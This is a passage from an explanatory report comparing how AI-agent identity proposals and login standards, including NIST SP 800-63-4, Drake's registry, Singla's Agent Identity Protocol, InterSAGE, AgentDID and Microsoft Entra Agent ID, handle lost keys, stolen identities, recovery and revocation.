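A forced reset like Moltbook's defeats this design. Once the service has cancelled every key, no agent can use its old key to contest a replacement request. Every owner also has a legitimate reason to ask for a replacement in the same week, so an impostor's request would look like all the others.

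### Synced passkeys

Synced passkeys survive the loss of a device because Apple, Google or a password manager encrypts them and copies them to each of the owner's devices. A new phone gets them after the owner logs in and, usually, enters the PIN of an earlier device. The security of every passkey synced through that account then depends on the account's recovery rules.

An agent can't readily use a spare hardware security key, because the standard expects a person to touch or unlock the device at each login. The administrator can use one to log in to the console that controls the agent's keys. The nearest equivalent for the agent is a secrets manager that stores its key on several servers. The key then survives a disk failure, but anyone who breaks into the secrets manager gets the keys of every agent the firm runs.

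### Proving identity again under NIST's rules

An owner with no spare, no guardian and no synced copy has to prove who they are from the beginning. The most detailed public rules for this are in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, the 2025 edition. They recognise four methods of account recovery:

- a code that the holder saved at enrollment
- a code that the issuer sends to a registered postal address, email address or phone, valid for 24 hours by email and ten minutes by phone
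- a code that the issuer sends to a contact the holder named earlier
- a repeat of the original identity check

For an account that normally requires two factors, the issuer can accept two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a factor that still works, or a repeated identity check. It must also notify the holder of every recovery. AWS lets an account owner back in with only a code sent to the inbox and another sent to the phone. Both are issued codes, so they don't seem to count as different methods.

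The guidelines bar email as a second factor at login, because opening an inbox doesn't show possession of a particular device, but oddly they allow it for recovery codes. Requiring a second method limits the damage. The guidelines also accept synced passkeys at the middle of their three assurance levels but not at the highest, which requires a key that nobody can copy off the device.

NIST wrote these rules for people who use government services, and they don't cover machines authenticating to one another. They can still apply to the agent owner's login, but they leave two gaps. First, a former administrator could pass a passport check, so the marketplace also needs proof that the caller still acts for the firm. Second, a service can repeat only a check it has already made. Moltbook had never checked anyone's identity documents, so comparing X accounts was about the most it could do.

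Repeated checks are also slow when many owners need them at once. At 15 minutes each, checking Moltbook's 17,000 owners would take 4,250 hours, or about 11 weeks for ten full-time staff. Hurried clerks approve more impostors, and an attacker who caused the mass loss of keys could plan for that.

### The designs compared

In the table, the thief has copied the agent's everyday key, and the insider works for the firm, the service or a company they rely on.

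| Design | Thief | Insider | Owner away | Mass loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the original X account | Owner can cancel the stolen key | Staff at X or the phone carrier could hand over the account | A false recovery goes unnoticed | Quick for everyone who still has the account |
| Spare key with separate powers | Can't remove the spare | Anyone who can open the safe | No deadline | Works if the service stored only public keys |
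| Next key committed beforehand | Can't replace the key | Anyone who holds the next key | No deadline | Each owner acts alone, with no queue |
| Ranked keys, 72 hours | Reversible unless the stolen key ranks first | The host can change keys, and the directory can delay an objection | Lost after three days | Every owner faces the same deadline |
| Guardians, three of five | Guardians approve a new key | Takes three to collude | Guardians can act for the owner | Works unless the guardians lost keys too |
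| Shares of a spare key | As for a spare key | Takes three to collude | Holders can rebuild the key | Works if the holders kept their shares |
| Waiting period | Can block the owner's request | Staff may waive the delay | A false claim succeeds | Nobody can object once the old keys are dead |
| Synced passkey on the owner's login | Can't reach the console | Staff who reset cloud accounts are a risk | No deadline | Copies survive on the devices |
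| Repeated identity check | Owner recovers with papers | A clerk can approve a forgery | Owner has to attend | Weeks of queues |

The designs work best in combination. The kitchen firm could commit to its next key in advance and split that key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it. With a 5% yearly chance of losing the everyday key and the 0.86% chance that too few holders can be reached, the risk of a lockout is about 0.04% a year. That is close to the 0.027% calculated earlier for the marketplace's two-of-three rule. No employee of the marketplace or the phone carrier can give the identity away. The arrangement takes the firm an afternoon's work and a yearly check that the five still have their shares.

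Most owners won't set up recovery unprompted, especially for an agent they are only trying out. Moltbook's later policy of blocking an agent until its owner sets up a login avoids this problem, but it also stops harmless agents whose owners never read the message. A marketplace could wait until an agent has something to lose. For example, it might let a new agent place prepaid orders immediately but require a recovery arrangement before granting it credit or holding a balance for it. At that point the everyday key still works and can approve the change.

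## What agent-identity proposals specify for loss, theft and revocation

An identity system for agents must specify who may enroll an agent, who may replace its key, who may revoke it, and what happens when every key is lost. Current proposals differ most on the last question. One rules out recovery on principle, another provides a single-use emergency key, and others don't appear to address it.

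Several of the most detailed proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author submits a new version. Individuals submitted the three drafts named below, and the IETF has neither adopted nor endorsed them. Despite their similar names, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), *Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) and the paper *AIP*, which reviewed early drafts, propose three separate systems. Cao and Arango Gutierrez's draft was due to expire in September 2026, and Singla's version 03, discussed here, expires on 12 December.

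### Trust tiers in the Agent Identity Registry System

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026; version 05, October) has the most explicit rules on loss. The system is modeled on domain name registration. One central registry keeps a permanent record for each agent, and competing companies, called registrars, enroll agents and issue their tokens. A governance authority, which does not exist yet, would set the rules. Drake runs 1id.com, a registrar that already enrolls agents, and both of the services that the draft lists as relying parties.

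Any agent can enroll, with or without a human behind it. The registrar checks that the agent controls a key and examines the evidence of where that key is kept, which determines the agent's trust tier:

| Tier | Where the key is kept | Limit on identities | Can share an identity with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Security chip in a physical computer | One per chip | Portable |
| Portable | Smart card or security token | One per token | Sovereign |
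| Enclave | Protected area of a processor | None from hardware | Virtual |
| Virtual | Key protected by a cloud provider | None from hardware | Enclave |
| Declared | Ordinary software | None from hardware | Other software keys |

The tiers describe how hard it is to copy a key or create many identities, not how an agent behaves. In the two highest tiers, a chip or token can only ever back one identity, so someone who buys a used server may find that its chip is already taken. If a registrar enrolls a chip under the wrong key, by mistake or by fraud, the rightful owner can never enroll it. Drake's remedy is to discipline the registrar, but the chip stays reserved.

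The registry's record contains no contact details for the agent's operator, although a registrar may keep some. This protects privacy, but it also means a marketplace can't find out from the registry who owns a stolen identity.

### Backup devices, the sponsor hold and the hardware lock

Before an agent's keys can be changed, a device already enrolled for that agent must sign a random, single-use challenge from the registry. The signature covers the exact change requested, so nobody can reuse it for a different one. A registrar passes the request on but can't make it on the agent's behalf, so an impostor who deceives the registrar's support staff still can't get a key replaced.

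An agent can enroll several devices. If one fails, another can sign for a replacement and the identity keeps its history. Drake suggests keeping a security token as a backup, but this wouldn't work for the kitchen firm's purchasing assistant. The assistant runs on a rented cloud server, which puts it in the virtual tier, and it can't share an identity with a security token, which belongs to the portable tier. The firm could instead use a key in the protected processor of the administrator's laptop. Moving the assistant up to the portable tier would permanently disable its cloud key and require the firm to plug a token into a computer of its own.

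The draft doesn't rank an agent's devices, so any of them can remove the others. An intruder on the assistant's server can't copy a protected key but can have the hardware sign with it. With those signatures, the intruder can enroll their own device, disable the laptop, and permanently decommission the identity.

Version 05 includes an optional defence called the sponsor hold. While it is on, the registry refuses to add or disable devices, move the identity to another registrar or decommission it, unless the current registrar has recorded a release. The registrar decides what to check before recording one, for example by calling the owner back. Every change still needs a signature, so the registrar cannot make changes itself. To make one of these changes, an attacker would have to obtain a device and also deceive the registrar.

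The hold has some weaknesses. A release permits one successful change of a given kind. If the firm obtains a release to disable a hijacked server's key, the intruder, who can still sign, could use it first to disable the laptop's key. Drake also forbids registrars to make a release harder to get than the hold itself. This keeps registrars from trapping customers, but a registrar that wants a careful check before each release must also require one when placing the hold.

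An owner can also irreversibly lock an identity to a single device. Drake's example is a surgical robot whose certification should never move to other hardware. If the device is lost, the owner loses control of the identity. The sponsor hold doesn't block this lock, so an intruder on a server with no backup could apparently lock the identity to that server and permanently prevent the owner from adding a backup.

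Much of this has not been implemented yet. The central registry's test version can create and check records, but its commands for changing them don't work yet. Drake's registrar can add, replace and lock devices, but its list of working features doesn't include the sponsor hold.

### The case for refusing recovery

If an owner loses every enrolled device, the agent's record survives, but no one can act as that agent again. Drake calls this "a deliberate security property", because an attacker could otherwise claim to have lost a device and enroll a new one under the same identity. In the draft's discussion of robot fleets, even proof of ownership, a warranty or a service receipt can't replace a missing key.

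The earlier cases support Drake's reasoning. Help desks, mobile carriers and Instagram's support tool could all give an account to someone without the old credential, and attackers exploited that power. They can't exploit it in a system where nobody has it. Owners also know the rule in advance and can prepare. Even with the refusal, an intruder who could edit the registry's database might still change the keys listed there.

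The cost depends on how many owners enroll a backup. Using the invented figures from before, a server's key has a 5% chance of loss each year and a spare has a 4% chance. In a registry of 10,000 agents, these would be the results if losses were independent:

| Devices per agent | Identities lost for good each year | Yearly chance that a thief gets a device |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 0.1% |
| Two | 20 | 0.2% |
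| Three | Fewer than 1 | 0.3% |

Two spares nearly eliminate lockouts, at a modest cost in theft risk. But few owners are likely to enroll three devices unprompted.

The rule is also hardest on owners who choose the strongest protection. An owner in the declared tier can copy the key file to a second disk in a minute, but a security chip is designed to prevent copying. Some owners may reasonably decide that the weaker tier is safer for them.

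A more basic objection is that the refusal moves recovery elsewhere. Suppose the assistant loses every device while it has €6,000 and two years of payment history on the marketplace. The firm can enroll a new identity, but will also call the marketplace, show its invoices and bank records, and ask for its money. The marketplace can hardly keep €6,000 from a customer who can prove its identity, so it will probably move the balance to the new one. The marketplace is then running the kind of recovery process that the registry refused to run, as is every other service where the firm has something to lose, and an impostor can try each of them.

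This is still better than a single weak help desk for the whole system, because an impostor who deceives one marketplace gets only that account. But the refusal is safe only if relying parties recover accounts carefully, and the draft leaves that to them. Drake would also allow a separate set of rules to let a custodian install a new key, as long as the rules openly described that custodian as a recovery authority.

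### A stolen identity that nobody can cancel

Theft is harder to handle than loss because the thief can keep using the identity. In Drake's system, no registrar, registry operator or governance authority may revoke an identity. An owner with a second device can use it to disable the stolen one, unless the thief disables the second device first. An owner without a second device can do nothing, and can't prepare by signing a cancellation in advance, because the signature has to cover a fresh challenge from the registry.

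Drake's main reason for excluding a power to revoke is to keep an agent's identity from depending on an administrator's goodwill. Domain owners, for example, can lose their names through suspension or a missed renewal. A power to revoke would also invite false reports. Drake accepts that courts and governments can still pressure the companies involved. A court could force a registrar out of the system, but that would cut off all of its agents at once, and each could then move to another registrar. A thief with a stolen device could also transfer the agent, since a transfer requires only a signature.

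The relying party therefore has to decide for itself whether to block an agent reported stolen. Suppose someone steals the machine that holds an agent's only device, and the owner asks the marketplace to block the agent. The marketplace can refuse the agent's identifier at once, because the identifier never changes. But the thief can still produce valid signatures and the owner can't, and the registry can't confirm who the owner is, so a competitor could make the same request to get a working agent blocked.

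When the marketplace first accepts an agent, it can prepare for this by recording a contact and a bank account for the owner. When a report arrives, it can then freeze the balance, call the contact back, and release money only to the recorded bank account. The registry also records when an identity's devices or registrar last changed. If the marketplace can see that date, it can limit orders for a few days after a change, much as some websites delay a reset.

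None of this helps a supplier that the owner has never dealt with. The record has no field for a theft report, so the stolen identity would look like a two-year-old agent with a clean history. Drake expects separate reputation services to supply such warnings. Those services would then decide which reports to believe, and an agent they wrongly listed could lose its business even though no one had revoked it.

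### The fallback key in Singla's Agent Identity Protocol

Singla divides these powers among several keys. A principal, who must be a person or organisation and not another agent, signs a statement authorising the agent, and a registry checks the statement before accepting the agent. For riskier permissions, the principal's identity must be tied to a web domain, so anyone who controls the kitchen firm's website could publish a new key in the firm's name.

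| Key | What its holder can do | What its holder can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's everyday key | Act as the agent and replace itself | Change the fallback key |
| Fallback key | Replace the everyday key once | Work a second time |
| Principal's key | Revoke the agent or change its permissions | Replace the agent's key |

A thief who copies the everyday key can replace it and lock the firm out, but only until the firm uses the fallback key it keeps in a safe. The registry then installs the firm's new key, marks the old one as compromised and publishes that fact. The fallback key works only once, so the firm should register a new one in the same request. The purchasing assistant could therefore recover from a theft without a clerk or a waiting period. However, a thief who gets the fallback key can take over the identity permanently, so Singla advises storing it apart from the everyday key.

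An owner can register a fallback key only at enrollment or during an emergency replacement, and anyone who skips that step can never add one. This rule stops a thief who has the everyday key from adding their own fallback, but it also means owners must plan for loss when they have the least reason to care about it.

If both keys are gone, the principal revokes the old identity and enrolls a new one, which has to build up its reputation and permissions again. Unlike in Drake's system, the principal can at least stop a thief, because its right to revoke doesn't depend on the agent's keys. Only the principal or an agent higher in the chain of delegation can request a revocation. The registry can revoke an agent on its own in a few automatic cases, such as when a parent agent's revocation extends to its children, but not because a competitor complains.

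How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the risk of the permission. For low-risk permissions, services can rely on a signed list that the registry updates within 15 minutes, long enough for a thief to perform 9,000 actions at ten a second. For riskier ones, services have to check every request with the registry and, unlike browsers with their soft-fail policy, refuse it if the registry doesn't respond. An outage at the registry would therefore stop every agent using those permissions. If the principal asks to revoke an agent's descendants, that revocation has to spread within 60 seconds.

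Two rules in Singla's draft could turn an ordinary problem into a permanent lockout. After a theft, Singla advises revoking immediately and then, if the fallback key is safe, using it to keep the identity. But full revocation is permanent, so an administrator who hurriedly chose it would destroy the identity that the fallback key was meant to save. The draft also lets a registry fully revoke any agent that fails to check in within a set time, for which it recommends 24 hours. If a registry used this option and the purchasing assistant's server failed on a Saturday, the assistant would have lost its identity by Monday. Under Deochake's proposed heartbeat credentials, an agent that misses its heartbeats stops working only until they resume.

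### InterSAGE and AgentDID

Two research papers from 2026 focus more on proving who an agent is than on what happens after a loss. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a global registry that signs an identity card for each agent. The card links the developer who built the software, the code, the operator who runs it and the environment it runs in. The developer enrolls with a signing key, and the operator logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub.

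According to the proposal, an attacker has to fake all four parts at once. By its analysis, a thief with the operator's login does limited damage because the developer's and the code's signatures still protect the agent. That holds for a thief who wants to run altered software. But many firms will run the same purchasing software from the same developer, and a thief can run an unaltered copy. If the kitchen firm's administrator lost control of the Google account, an impostor could request a new card for genuine software in the firm's name. Only the record of the environment might then reveal the impostor.

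The operator or an administrator of the registry can revoke an agent's card, which also cancels the cards of every agent to which that agent has delegated work. An owner can therefore get help after a theft, but attackers gain a reason to deceive the registry's staff. To replace a key, the system creates a new one, revokes the old card and issues a new card with the same four parts. Zou and colleagues don't specify whether this requires approval with the old key, and they don't appear to address what happens if the owner has lost it. Their security analysis assumes an honest registry and keys that nobody can extract, so it excludes the failures at DigiNotar and Microsoft.

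In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent's owner creates two keys and records them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The agent uses the operational key for everyday work, and only the administrative key can change the record. If a thief copies the operational key, the owner uses the administrative key to replace it, and anyone who looks up the agent afterwards sees the new one. The agent keeps its other credentials because they refer to its identifier, not its key.

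Changing the record requires a key that it already lists, and Xu and colleagues don't appear to provide a way for an owner who loses both keys to regain control of it. They assume that owners and issuers carry out enrollment correctly. Services check whether a credential has expired, but the paper does not seem to include a way to revoke one early.

AgentDID adds an unusual check against copied keys. Before two agents continue a long task, one can ask the other for a signed fingerprint of their conversation so far. A thief who has the key but not the conversation can't compute it. The check doesn't help in a first conversation or against a thief who copied the whole server. It can also reject a legitimate agent that was just restored from an old backup, as if its key had been stolen.

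### Signed web requests and Microsoft Entra Agent ID

An IETF working group is standardising signed web requests under the name Web Bot Auth. In this scheme, whoever controls the operator's domain controls the agent's published keys, and services decide which domains they trust. An operator that loses every key can recover just by publishing a new one, but so can anyone who takes over the website, the domain account or the registry behind it, as the attackers did in Ghana. A service that has saved the keys may keep accepting a removed one until it checks again.

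Drake rejects domains as a basis for identity because their owners rent them. If the kitchen firm closed and let its domain lapse, a stranger could register it, publish a new key and take over the assistant's reputation. A marketplace could reduce this risk by treating an agent that returns with a new key after a long silence as a new customer.

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a commercial system, adds agents to the directory in which a company already manages its employees' logins. Agents of the same kind share a template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint, that holds the credentials used to obtain their tokens. Administrators can create agents, replace the blueprint's credentials, and disable one agent or all agents that share a blueprint. If every credential is lost, an administrator adds another and the agents keep their identities.

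For a company with good administrators, this is probably the most practical arrangement here, since lockout is rare and revocation takes a few clicks. But it also concentrates the risk, because anyone who steals a blueprint's credential can obtain tokens for every agent built from it, and one fraudulent reset of an administrator's login exposes them all.

Guidance from standards bodies mostly favours building on existing login standards, which leaves recovery to whoever runs the login system. Examples are South's white paper and the OpenID Foundation's comments to NIST. In a February 2026 concept paper for a proposed demonstration project, NIST asked, among other questions, how agents' keys should be issued, updated and revoked.

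### The rules compared

| Proposal | Who may enroll an agent | Who may replace its key | Who may revoke it | If every key is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Registry System (Drake) | Any agent, through a registrar | Holder of any enrolled device | Holder of any enrolled device | Nobody can regain control |
| Agent Identity Protocol (Singla) | A principal, who signs for it | Holder of the current key or the fallback key | The principal or a parent agent, and the registry in set cases | The principal revokes it and enrolls a new identity |
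| InterSAGE (Zou and colleagues) | An operator, using an enrolled developer's software | The registry issues a new card, but who must approve is unspecified | The operator or the registry's administrator | Apparently unspecified |
| AgentDID (Xu and colleagues) | Whoever creates its keys | Holder of the administrative key | Holder of the administrative key can remove the working key, but early revocation of credentials is apparently unspecified | Apparently unspecified |
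| Signed web requests | Whoever controls the domain | Whoever controls the domain | Whoever controls the domain | Publish a new key |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company's administrators | The company's administrators | The company's administrators | An administrator adds a credential |

The systems in the last two rows recover easily because they rely on a domain or an administrator's login, which can be recovered separately from the agent's keys. Drake's system has no authority outside those keys, so it has no recovery. Singla's draft falls between them, since the principal can end an agent's identity but can't take it over.

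### Personhood credentials for principals

Principals can lose their credentials too. A principal who is a private person may have no company directory or domain to fall back on, and a service may want to know that a real person is behind an agent without learning who that person is. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer can connect the pseudonyms. Adler and colleagues suggested that people could use the credentials to vouch for their AI assistants, which would let a service limit each person to, for example, three agents.

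Limiting each person to one credential makes a lost one hard to replace. If the issuer refuses to replace it, the person loses access to every service that requires one. If the issuer provides a second while the first still works, the person has two. The issuer therefore has to recognise the person, cancel the old credential and issue a new one, which it can do if it recorded at enrollment which credential it gave to whom.

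Cancelling the old credential doesn't close the accounts opened with it. The new credential produces new pseudonyms, and a service can't tell that the old and new ones belong to the same person, because the privacy protection is designed to prevent such linking. Someone who reported a loss every year could have six accounts at one service after five years, and could vouch for 18 agents instead of three.

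A service can limit this by asking every account holder to prove their credential again, perhaps once a year, so that accounts that depend on a cancelled credential would lapse. An honest person who lost a credential would also lose those accounts and their history, and couldn't show that they had ever owned them.

The issuer could instead put the same secret into the replacement, which would preserve the pseudonyms and accounts. But it would have to keep a copy of the secret, which would let it work out the person's pseudonym at every service. The replacement also wouldn't stop a thief, because the thief's copy would contain the same secret and the issuer couldn't cancel one without cancelling the other.
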